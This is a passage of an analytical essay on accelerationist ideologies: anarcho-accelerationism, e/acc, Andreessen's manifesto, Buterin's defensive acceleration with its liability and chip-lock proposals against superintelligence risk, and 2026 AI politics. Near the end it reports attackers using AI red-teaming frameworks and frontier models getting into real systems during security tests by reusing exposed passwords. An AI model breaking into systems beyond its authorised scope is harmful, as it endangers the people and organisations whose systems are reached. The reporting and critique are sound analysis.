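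She sees a similar mixture in cyberpunk fiction. It attracts her because its characters can remake their bodies and are free of family, tradition and even nature, but she expects real capitalism to lock people into jobs for life under giant corporations. She uses Fisher's criticism of Land to separate the uprooting she wants from the forces that fix people in place again. Gillis and Berger had already argued much the same. The essay is incomplete as an argument against degrowth, because it objects to stillness without answering the concerns about carbon emissions and limited resources that advocates of degrowth raise.

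The Triptych's second essay, subtitled *Technology is an engine of possibility*, discusses people who reject or fear this attraction. Elsewhere on the site, the Neon Vagabond writer says she wants "fully automated luxury market anarchism", condemns OpenAI, and imagines a non-profit foundation that could have done the company's work better. She thinks the left has handed the future to its opponents by turning against technology.

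Her practical advice is much bleaker. Neon Vagabond's *Accelerationist manifesto for surviving becoming part of the permanent underclass* assumes that either AI will take over much of the economy's work or the AI bubble will burst and bring down the economy. She was living on about $1,550 a month from technical contracts and meat packing. She recommends cutting expenses, storing food, running a home server for friends and learning to take a "dark excitement" in the upheaval. She admits that people with children may find much of this impossible.

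She also advises readers to pay for access to open-weight AI models, whose files anyone can download. No company can withdraw a model once people have copies, and many firms can compete to run it cheaply. She rents access because a computer able to run a reasonable model at home cost at least $2,000, enough for 100 months of a $20 monthly subscription. Her reasoning applies the market-anarchist argument about patents on a small scale. It works well for models that already exist, but somebody still has to pay to train the next one and then give it away.

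The manifesto says that labour organising won't save anyone, although its writer belongs to a supermarket union, which she calls "excellent right now". It tells readers that they won't fix things, alone or with others, and that they should avoid activist groups that spend their time on lobbying and protest. That is hard to reconcile with her complaint that the left has given up on the future. Her examples of good adaptation are also more collective than her advice. One is Vouch, a system in which software projects swamped by poor AI-written code share information about which contributors they trust.

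### Does nobody steer?

Fatalism is the belief that something will happen whatever anyone does. Garton and Berger both deny that they mean "do nothing", but they say that collective action can't direct the process in the long run. The argument for this tends to treat the claim that no one can direct the process alone, which is almost certainly true, as if it showed that people can't direct it together.

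Suppose ten boats share a fishing ground where the stock grows by 80 tonnes a year. If each boat catches 10 tonnes a year, the stock shrinks by 20 tonnes. If one crew stays ashore all year, the stock still shrinks by 10 tonnes. If all ten crews cut their catch to 8 tonnes each, it stops shrinking. The crews can save the fish only by acting together, but they don't have to track every fish or ban better nets. They may not need a state either. The political economist Elinor Ostrom described fishers at Alanya, in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing spots and moved to the next spot each day, under rules they had worked out themselves.

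Michael had asked Berger for something like this. He wanted people to help guide the process, "not completely control" it, and Berger replied that large-scale steering would require an "incredible reduction" in the number of variables. That reply addresses complete control, which Michael hadn't asked for. Berger could still say that eight billion people can't reach an agreement the way ten crews can. That is a serious difficulty, but its size depends on how many people have to agree, and for some technologies only a few firms or governments would need to. Establishing whether anyone has slowed a technology this way takes historical evidence, which homeostats can't provide.

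Berger's own recommendations also count against his position. He says agorism and exit would further the process, but if enough people trading outside the law can weaken a state, then collective action makes a difference, and it could do so in other directions too. The claim that every institution breaks down in the long run doesn't answer this objection, because institutions can still be worth having before then, just as doctors are worth having even though every patient eventually dies.

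In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), the philosopher Reza Negarestani accepts that societies sometimes reach points where no amount of thinking can control their direction. But he wants institutions that let people challenge decisions, notice failures and repair them, so that a society's course stays "corrigible even when no one is in charge". Airlines and regulators do something like this when they investigate a crash and change the rules for every aircraft of the same type, although nobody runs aviation as a whole.

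Negarestani mainly criticizes Land, whom he accuses of treating whatever wins as justified. The charge doesn't fit Garton, who never says the process is right. It comes closer to fitting when Garton responds with "Olympian laughter" to people who propose to "save humanity", because laughing lets him avoid saying which of their proposals would fail, and why.

In a reply to Michael on Synthetic Zero, Berger himself wrote that u/acc is first of all "not a political philosophy", although a politics of liberation could partly be drawn from it. If the theory and the politics can be separated, an anarchist could agree that change is speeding up and still try to influence it with other people. *Peaceful Anarcho-Accelerationism* (2026), one of the few texts to adopt the name, takes roughly this position, treating full automation as certain and the question of who will control it as open.

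## Effective accelerationism and the Techno-Optimist Manifesto

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement for building AI fast and with little regulation, is the branch of accelerationism with rich backers and allies in government. Its supporters share Garton and Berger's doubt that anyone can plan a complex society, but they think people can and should speed up technological change rather than give up trying to influence it.

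In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He admits that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them fear that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their online profiles.

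In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* reports that Verdon's company, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on the physics of systems out of equilibrium. Verdon also bases his philosophy on this physics.

Verdon has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at "zero or near zero". But he and another pseudonymous founder, bayeslord, have said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare, which bayeslord compared to reliability engineering. They object to basing decisions about what to build on fear. This position is fairly moderate, but the argument they wrote in 2022 is much less so.

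### From physics to free markets

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the work of Jeremy England, a physicist who proposed that matter with an outside source of energy can rearrange itself to absorb more of that energy and give it off as heat, a process called dissipative adaptation. A tree does something similar when it captures sunlight, uses it to grow and make seeds, and slightly warms its surroundings.

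Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy. Evolution is then a special case, because organisms that capture energy well leave more copies of themselves. Intelligence finds ways to capture energy faster than evolution does. A fox can learn in an afternoon where the rabbits are, whereas an instinct takes many generations to evolve. In their account, companies and states are larger organisms made up of people, and capitalism directs resources to those useful to civilisation as a whole. Jezos and bayeslord therefore call capitalism a form of intelligence, and credit Land with emphasising this.

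Their case against regulation relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which states that the average fitness of a population rises in proportion to the variance in fitness. In an invented example, half of a city's bread comes from bakeries that grow by 10 per cent a year and half from bakeries that grow by 30 per cent, so total sales rise by 20 per cent in the first year. The faster bakeries then have about 54 per cent of the market, so total sales rise by 20.8 per cent in the second year. If the two growth rates had been twice as far apart, at 0 and 40 per cent, total growth would still have started at 20 per cent but would have reached 23.3 per cent in the second year, an increase four times as large.

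Jezos and bayeslord argue that regulators reduce this variety, because they have only a crude model of a chaotic system and tend to make the system more uniform to fit it. In their view, a civilisation that governs itself this way will eventually fall behind a freer one, so they would rely on markets to show what each new technology is good for.

Fisher's theorem concerns growth, and growth may not be good for anyone. The theorem applies just as well if the faster bakeries grow by putting sawdust in the bread. Selection also uses up the variety it depends on, because once the fastest bakery has the whole market, there are no competitors left to select from. Jezos and bayeslord ought therefore to worry about monopolies as much as about regulators, but they don't discuss monopolies. A market anarchist could adopt this part of their argument almost unchanged.

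The physics supports much less than they claim. One of the results they cite, which the physicist Gavin Crooks derived in the late 1990s, compares a process with its exact reversal:

probability of the process ÷ probability of its reversal = e^(ΔS/k)

ΔS is the entropy that the process produces, roughly a measure of how far it spreads energy out, and k is a physical constant. If ΔS is ten times k, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. This explains why broken eggs don't put themselves back together. But the formula alone isn't enough to predict whether an egg will break or hatch, because that depends on how fast each process runs and what stands in its way. Petrol can sit in a tank for years, although burning it would produce a great deal of entropy. The argument therefore lacks a step from Crooks's formula to a ranking of whole civilisations.

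The claim has still spread. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an online essay, calls it "somewhat memetically sticky" and describes it as a supposed principle that favours ever more complex and productive life, where countries and markets count as life-like. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, the philosopher Émile Torres notes that England's theory is highly speculative and that England did not extend it to economics.

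### Climbing the Kardashev scale

Verdon measures progress by energy. In practice, he says, accelerating effectively means "climbing the Kardashev gradient". The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to classify civilisations by how much power they use. In the version most people now know, a Type I civilisation uses all the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation uses all the energy of its star, and a Type III civilisation uses all the energy of its galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps between the types with a formula:

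K = (log₁₀ P − 6) ÷ 10

P is the power a civilisation uses, in watts. Type I corresponds to 10¹⁶ watts, and each further type to ten billion times as much as the one before. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts (2 × 10¹³), counting all fuels and electricity. Its logarithm is about 13.3. Subtracting 6 leaves 7.3, and dividing by 10 gives 0.73.

The scale is logarithmic, so doubling the world's energy use would raise K by only 0.03. Humanity would need 500 times as much power as it uses now to reach Type I. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, that would take about 314 years, and reaching Type II would take about 1,160 more.

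The scale also counts the energy people use rather than what they get from it. An LED bulb gives the same light as a filament bulb for about a sixth of the electricity, so a city that switches to LEDs moves slightly down the scale. A power station that only heated an empty field would move the city up. Verdon could answer that people always find new uses for the energy they save, and over centuries he may well be right. In that case energy matters because of its uses, so it makes more sense to measure those.

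### What the universe favours and what people should want

Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc "aims to follow the 'will of the universe'". They put the phrase in quotation marks, but their argument depends on something like it, because even if physics did favour civilisations that capture more energy, it would not follow that anyone should want such a civilisation. Torres calls inferring what ought to be from what is a fallacy that any philosophy undergraduate would recognise.

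A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* makes the objection with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but tells her that it wouldn't be right. He says that her death is the will of the universe and that the nitrogen, carbon and phosphorus in her body will feed younger living things, then spends the rest of the visit explaining how this works. His explanation may be true, but it isn't a reason to leave the cancer untreated.

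I think another reader gave e/acc's best reply. This reader wrote that life, which captures energy in order to preserve itself, is what's worth expanding, and that e/acc never meant accepting whatever happens. Humans have the best chance of taking life to other planets, the reader argued, so anything that wipes them out is bad.

That deals with the doctor, but the physics then adds very little to the argument. "Life is worth expanding" is a value judgement, and no theorem about entropy supports it. Someone who accepts it can still ask whether expanding life means more energy use, more creatures or better lives, since these can conflict. For example, the Kardashev scale would rank a machine civilisation with no people above ten billion contented people if the machines used a thousand times as much energy.

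Jezos and bayeslord come close to accepting this. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect intelligence to need other materials to spread to the stars. They compare people who fear being replaced to an ancestral species that fears its own descendants. They also dismiss the worry that the machines might be intelligent without being conscious, arguing that such machines would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they give no evidence for this. One could just as easily guess that a machine that uses no energy on having experiences would have the advantage, in which case the growth they recommend could leave no conscious beings to enjoy it.

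A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "horrifically disingenuous" to suggest that Jezos would tolerate murderous AI. The commenter argues that Jezos values consciousness and so would think a world with less of it was worse. The commenter thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets make AI behave well without outside help, which is a question of fact.

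E/acc's supporters could also avoid the fallacy by appealing to survival. Groups that grow tend to displace groups that don't, so people who want their own society to last should make it grow. The "ought" comes from their wish to survive, and history provides some of the evidence that growth helps. But this argument only supports growth that helps those people survive. If the fastest-growing things in the future are machines that don't need people, the same reasoning gives people a motive to slow those machines down.

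### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen co-founded the web browser company Netscape and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) leaves out nearly all of Verdon's physics. Andreessen wrote it as a creed, in short paragraphs that mostly begin "We believe".

Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He thinks free markets produce technology best, and he relies on Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge. He also claims that markets "prevent monopolies and cartels". Market anarchists believe this only of markets without state privilege.

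Andreessen also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep about 2 per cent of the value it creates. Because the rest goes to everyone else, he calls innovation "inherently philanthropic". But if a technology creates $10 trillion of value, 2 per cent is $200 billion, which can buy a good deal of political influence.

Andreessen credits Land with the idea of the "techno-capital machine", which produces growth without end, but disagrees with him about whether it serves people. Land sees people as temporary hosts of a process that will leave them behind. Andreessen writes that the machine "works for us" and may be the most pro-human thing there is. He offers little argument for this beyond the rise in wages and living standards over the past three centuries. Those gains came while production still depended on human workers, and Land's forecast is about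 what happens once it no longer does.

The manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints", including Land, Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Hayek, Ayn Rand's character John Galt, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism. Andreessen also adapts a passage from Marinetti's 1909 manifesto, which said poetry must be a violent attack on unknown forces, and replaces poetry with technology. Noys has long warned that today's accelerationists repeat the Futurists' worship of the machine, and Andreessen's manifesto is a very clear example.

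Andreessen's ambitions for energy are as large as Verdon's. He wants to raise everyone to "the energy consumption level we have" and then increase that a thousandfold. Americans use about 9,000 watts each. For today's 8.2 billion people, a thousand times that comes to about 7.4 × 10¹⁶ watts, or 1.09 on the Kardashev scale. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. If this energy came from nuclear reactors on Earth, as Andreessen's enthusiasm for fission and fusion suggests, it would add about 60 per cent to the heat the planet absorbs from the sun and warm the planet by roughly 30 degrees. Most of this growth would have to happen off Earth, and he does expect people to settle other planets.

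Andreessen says his enemies are bad ideas rather than bad people. These ideas include central planning, monopolies, regulatory capture and the precautionary principle, which he blames for the failure to build more nuclear power stations. He also describes a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology, under names such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "existential risk". He says slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Andreessen is right that people die when a cure comes late, but he leaves out deaths caused by releasing something too early, which should also count.

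Andreessen calls techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. Meyer (2023) disputed both claims the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Meyer is plainly right about the politics, since Andreessen attacks socialism, says a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals", and wants America and its allies to have strong armed forces.

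### The Extropian connection

The Extropians were technology enthusiasts of the 1990s who valued progress and opposed attempts to restrain it. If they were anarcho-capitalists and e/acc descended from them, then e/acc would have anarchist roots of a kind. Torres treats e/acc as a variant of a bundle of related ideologies that includes Extropianism, transhumanism and effective altruism. The name of Verdon's company, Extropic, also seems to echo Extropianism.

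That is evidence of a resemblance, but not of descent from anarcho-capitalism. Jezos and bayeslord never mention the Extropians in their *Notes* and contrast their view with transhumanism. The anarcho-capitalist economist David Friedman is among Andreessen's patron saints, but Andreessen quotes only his remark that people do things for others out of love, for money or because of force. Andreessen expects markets to pay for national defence and welfare.

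Jezos and bayeslord come closest to anarcho-capitalism in a footnote about network states, which are online communities that become countries, an idea from the investor Balaji Srinivasan. They imagine an "archipelago" of network states competing for members and capital. This resembles the company-states of Yarvin and Land, and it would create more states rather than abolish them.

### The case for speed in Washington

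In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and made David Sacks his AI "czar". Sacks is a technology investor who co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast popular with investors. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the policy he helped design as moving fast, removing regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophic risk, as the main threat. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

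The policy was first seriously tested in May 2026, when the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough for officials to consider reviewing leading models before their release. The plan allowed 90 days for a review. Sacks and industry leaders warned that this was a very long time in AI and would help China catch up, and Trump weakened the plan. Sacks had left his White House post but was co-chairing the council that formally advises the president on science. Its members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Andreessen, one of e/acc's best-known supporters.

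In September a former Anthropic researcher's warnings about AI caused a stir in Washington. Trump called the fear of a superintelligence that threatens humanity a hoax and said he would allow no slowdown (CBS News, *Trump vows to form "AI Force"*). According to *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026), officials and executives began competing to be the next AI czar. The administration was also running a pro-AI meme campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy (Gold, 2026, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*). Critics told Fortune that this was a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*).

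The industry also spent money on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025, wants a single federal AI law that overrides state AI laws. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. Public First, a rival network whose main backer is Anthropic, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

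After that the industry became cautious. By late October only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent money on three competitive races in November, and its preferred candidate lost each one. It spent the most on a Senate race (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency funds together spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

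The results don't show that voters rejected the case for speed itself. As Gage points out, Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, so it is hard to separate the effect of AI money from that of a bad year for Republicans. Funds that favoured safety or opposed the industry also spent more, $44.4 million against $27.9 million. The ballot measures are better evidence of public feeling, although people may vote against a data centre because of their electricity bills and have no view on how fast AI should develop.

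It is also unclear how much of this counts as effective accelerationism. Trump and Sacks appeal to national power and competition with China, not to entropy. Jezos and bayeslord's reasons for distrusting top-down control would also apply to an "AI Force", since a government that promotes one technology and attacks its critics also reduces variety.

### Where anarchists agree and disagree

The anarchist positions in the table come from Gillis, Berger, Carson and the writer of Neon Vagabond, who don't agree on everything themselves.

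| | Jezos, bayeslord and Andreessen | Anarchist texts |
|---|---|---|
| The state | Less regulation; Andreessen wants strong armed forces | Abolish it |
| Large firms | Good as long as they compete | Mostly products of state privilege |
| Patents and copyright | Not discussed | Abolish them |
| Open AI models | E/acc supporters favour them, so that good AIs can check bad ones | Good, because no company can withdraw them |
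| Growth | The goal, or the source of everything good | Good if it gives people more freedom |
| Human beings | One stage of intelligence (Jezos and bayeslord), or the machine's masters (Andreessen) | Free to change themselves or to stay as they are |

Andreessen and Carson agree most in opposing regulation that protects big companies. If a government required every AI developer to pay for $50 million of testing, a company with a budget of $5 billion would lose 1 per cent of it, while a laboratory with $20 million would have to close. Andreessen counts regulatory capture among his enemies, and Carson has made the same complaint about other industries for decades. But Carson would also abolish the privileges that companies enjoy, such as patents and transport subsidies, which Andreessen's manifesto doesn't mention. The federal law that Leading the Future wants would mean fewer rules for companies,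 which an anarchist might welcome, and more power for the central government, which an anarchist would not.

Open models are the closest thing e/acc and anarcho-accelerationism have to a shared policy. E/acc supports them on the grounds that many good AIs will stop a bad one, which Torres compares to the gun lobby's argument about good guys with guns. The comparison also fits Gillis, who expects widespread access to powerful tools to give everyone a veto. Both arguments are weaker if attacking is easier than defending, a problem Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration tries to solve. E/acc's allies in industry are also less committed to openness than its theorists are, since OpenAI does not release the weights of its leading models.

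The disagreement about growth is deeper. Suppose better machines allow a woman to earn her living in three days a week, and she spends the other four in her garden. Gillis thinks this is the purpose of technology, because the woman has more choices. But she adds less to her society's score on the Kardashev scale than if she had worked all week and used more energy.

Gillis isn't attached to the human body in its present form either, and he thinks people would owe compassion and liberty to any artificial minds they created. He and Verdon could therefore agree that a mind in a machine may matter as much as one in a brain. But Gillis starts from individuals and their choices, whereas Jezos and bayeslord start from civilisation as an organism and treat individuals as its parts. Gillis would say that declining to merge with a machine is a person's own business. Jezos and bayeslord wouldn't force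 anyone to merge, but they expect evolution to favour those who do.

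## Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration

Gillis and the e/acc movement both rely on defence being about as easy as attack. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, thinks people can help bring this about by choosing what to build first. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc.

Vitalik Buterin proposed defensive acceleration in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), a month after Andreessen's manifesto. Buterin shares Andreessen's enthusiasm and thinks that delaying useful technology by even ten years does great harm. But he argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in the right direction. His evidence is mostly environmental. The ozone layer is recovering because governments made agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, and solar panels improved so much because decades of public concern about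 the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them. If he is right, people have sometimes steered technology together, which Garton and Berger thought they couldn't do.

### Mountains and castles

The "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". The last comes from effective altruists, who had already proposed developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Buterin adds a political argument that where attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may end up ruling them. He says Switzerland can leave most of its power with its cantons partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. He says the same of the "anarchist societies" of Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia described by James Scott, the political scientist Berger cited. Buterin calls the open Eurasian steppe, which had no such protection, the opposite of a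 utopia.

Buterin's second test is whether a technology spreads power or concentrates it. A castle is good for defence, but it also helped a lord dominate the villages around it. In his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he explains what goes wrong when people drop part of the programme. Those who want speed and decentralisation without defence face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes over permanently. Those who want a central authority to defend everyone forget that the authority can be the source of the danger. He gives the example of the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid was airborne. Those who want decentralised defence but no growth lose the benefits of technology, and anyone who secretly keeps developing it will overtake them.

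Gillis welcomed the attacker's advantage because he thought it would give everyone a veto. Buterin expects it to lead to a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. The example of Zomia supports Buterin's view. Its people didn't need the power to threaten the lowlands to stay free, because armies struggled to reach them.

### From air filters to Community Notes

*My techno-optimism* divides defensive technology into four fields. The first is large-scale physical defence, where Buterin thinks people underrate sturdy infrastructure. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, and Starlink's satellite internet has helped keep Ukraine connected.

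The second is defence against disease, including air filters, cheap tests and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades away because filters have already slowed it and because 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their air tester beeps and stay at home when they test positive.

In a hypothetical outbreak, each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters halve that to 1.5. If 60 per cent of people follow the advice and pass the virus to only a quarter as many people as everyone else does, the average falls to 0.825. A thousand new cases then shrink to about 146 after ten rounds of infection. Without the filters, the average would be 1.65, and a thousand cases would become about 150,000. The outbreak would keep growing with either measure alone, but the two together stop it without a lockdown.

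Cyber defence, the third field, covers attacks where it's easy to agree who the attacker is. Buterin's favourite tool here is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A voter could use one to prove that she is a citizen of a particular country and hasn't voted already, without revealing which citizen she is.

In the fourth field, "info defence", people disagree about who is attacking. Buterin admires Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter, because it favours notes that people with opposing politics both find helpful. Suppose 800 left-wing and 200 right-wing users rate two notes. Every left-wing user and no right-wing user approves of the first, so it gets 80 per cent approval overall. The second gets 60 per cent approval from each group. A simple vote would favour the first note, but a system like Community Notes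 would favour the second.

### Liability first, then a switch

None of these tools would necessarily stop a superintelligent AI. Critics from the AI safety community told Buterin that such an AI might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready, so people would also have to slow down the dangerous work. In *d/acc* he calls this the most compelling objection to his first essay and says what he would support if the risk were high and the time short.

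Buterin's first choice is liability, which would let people sue whoever was responsible for damage caused by an AI. He prefers this to detailed rules, which go out of date. A 2024 California bill covered models that cost over $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Buterin would hold users liable first, since they decide what an AI does, and add the companies that offer or develop it because many users couldn't pay for a disaster. He also suggests holding people liable if an AI hacks their equipment, to encourage them to secure it.

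Suppose better security would cost a water company £2 million a year and remove a 1 per cent yearly chance that an AI takes over its pumps and does £500 million of damage. The expected damage is £5 million a year, so the security is worth buying. But if the company would bear only £20 million of the damage, its own expected loss is £200,000 a year, and it won't buy the security. Full liability should fix this if the company can pay for all the damage. A company worth £100 million can't, so its expected loss is at most £1 million a year, which is still less than the security costs. The law would also have to make it buy insurance.

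If liability weren't enough, Buterin would accept a way to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. A training run that takes three months would take two and a half years with a tenth of the machines, and 25 years with a hundredth. Manufacturers would build a lock into industrial AI chips, but not consumer ones. The locked chips would run only if three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, signed a permission every week. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies couldn't exempt an ally from a shutdown.

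The lock would take time to become useful, because chips that companies already own don't have it. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, the new ones would take more than three years to make up 90 per cent of it. Buterin calls both liability and the lock temporary, because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier.

### How much of it is anarchist?

The anarchists would share Buterin's distrust of plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. Balvi, an organisation he is involved with that funds research on airborne disease, requires its projects to be open source. Through Ethereum, he also has practical experience of running something large without a state. He describes it as an attempt at "the old libertarian dream" of a market society where social pressure, rather than government, keeps monopolies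 in check.

Ethereum's record is mixed evidence for market anarchism. The network is safer if its members run several independently written programs, but at one point more than 70 per cent of it ran on a single one, Prysm. No patent or licence caused this. Members then cut Prysm's share to below 45 per cent without a government, but *My techno-optimism* stresses that this took deliberate, coordinated effort and didn't happen automatically through the market. Buterin therefore doubts that competition among many AIs would keep any one from dominating, especially if the strongest could improve itself.

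Buterin differs from the anarchists in choosing which technologies to accelerate and in accepting some public restraint. He describes d/acc to libertarians as a kind of techno-libertarianism that will accept government intervention if cultural pressure fails. The chip lock would need a law that binds every manufacturer. It would also let any one of the three bodies stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. The rule against exemptions prevents favouritism, but one body could still threaten a shutdown to get something else it wants.

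### Nielsen's objections

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) published a friendly but searching response, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, two days after the first essay. He liked how Buterin balances aims that others treat as opposites, but doubted that anyone could reliably sort technologies into offensive and defensive ones. Governments with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive. Calling a technology offensive whenever its owners can use it to kill people would wrongly include vaccines, because a group can kill people by withholding one.

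Buterin admitted that some cases are ambiguous. He compared "defence" to "freedom", a word people still find useful although they argue about its limits. That is a fair answer for air filters, which have little offensive use, but a much weaker one for AI, the technology most important to the argument and one of the hardest to classify. Buterin could reply by classifying projects instead of whole technologies, since paying people to repair software is clearly more defensive than paying them to break into it.

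Nielsen also asked who would pay for safety. It is often a public good, meaning people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. If a £3,000 air filter saves a café owner £500 in sick pay and saves her customers £10,000 in costs from illness, she probably won't buy it. Nielsen thinks the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit. A market anarchist would object to higher profits as a remedy, because drug companies' profits depend heavily on patents.

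Buterin prefers to fund open projects directly, and *d/acc* describes several ways to do it. One is quadratic funding, which sets a project's funding by adding up the square roots of all the contributions and squaring the total. If a hundred people give £1 each, their project gets £10,000, whereas a project with a single £100 contribution gets only £100. This rewards broad support, but Buterin concedes that it can become a popularity contest in which obscure code that everyone else's software relies on gets nothing. His newer method, deep funding, asks jurors smaller questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models estimate the remaining answers, and the jurors' answers are used to choose which models to trust.

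Two of Nielsen's other objections are harder to answer. He points out that his web browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he is "stuck with what I'm given". Open tools can leave most of the power with the few people able to modify them, which is a problem for Gillis as well. Nielsen also worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and would be easy to make if anyone knew how. He thinks the only sensible protection against these is not to discover them. The response to ozone damage is not a useful precedent here, because governments had years to react after scientists noticed the damage.

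### Who gained from AI hacking in 2026?

Software security is a good test of the argument, because the same AI can look for flaws on behalf of a program's maintainer or a thief. In September 2026 defenders still seemed to be coping. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were releasing fixes at record rates and that attacks had not risen to match. But Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that this would probably change, because defenders couldn't yet use AI as freely as attackers. A hospital, for example, can't let an AI experiment with the system that holds its patients' records, while a thief doesn't mind if his AI crashes the machines it fails to break into.

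Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, described the attacks as fast and cheap. The attackers used "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let AI carry out much of an attack. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, they combined these with cheap open models or access from illegal resellers. The frameworks were meant for red teaming, in which an organisation attacks its own systems to find the weak points before others do. Buterin would presumably have counted them as defensive, so they illustrate Nielsen's difficulty.

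After a flaw is found, someone still has to check the report, write a fix, test it and persuade users to install it. Much of this work falls to the maintainers of obscure code whom Buterin wants to fund.

Giving everyone the same tool doesn't help everyone equally. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and a cheap open model makes that flaw easier to find. This counts against the e/acc idea that good AIs will cancel out bad ones, at least while repairs are slow.

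Keeping models closed would not necessarily have prevented the attacks. Some attackers used illegal resellers instead of open models, and the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. During the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had also got into real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. This fits Buterin's warning that danger can come from the centre. Judging open access requires knowing how many attacks open models made possible and how many they helped to prevent, and a rise in the total number of attacks doesn't show either.

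Cryptography may be a harder case for d/acc, because it is one of Buterin's main examples of a technology that favours defence, but it favours defence only while certain mathematical problems remain too hard to solve. In October Buterin warned that AI could weaken it (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that by early December the American government and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. Defenders can recover if they switch in time, but a mathematical discovery can evidently change which side a technology favours.

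### The dispute over open models

In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing limits on open-weight models that the Trump administration was considering. Masnick (2026) reported on Techdirt that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late and Anthropic didn't sign. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban. It wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and action against chip smuggling and large-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Masnick thought these proposals would ban everything that makes open models good. In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, Iaso (2026) called them a ban in all but name.

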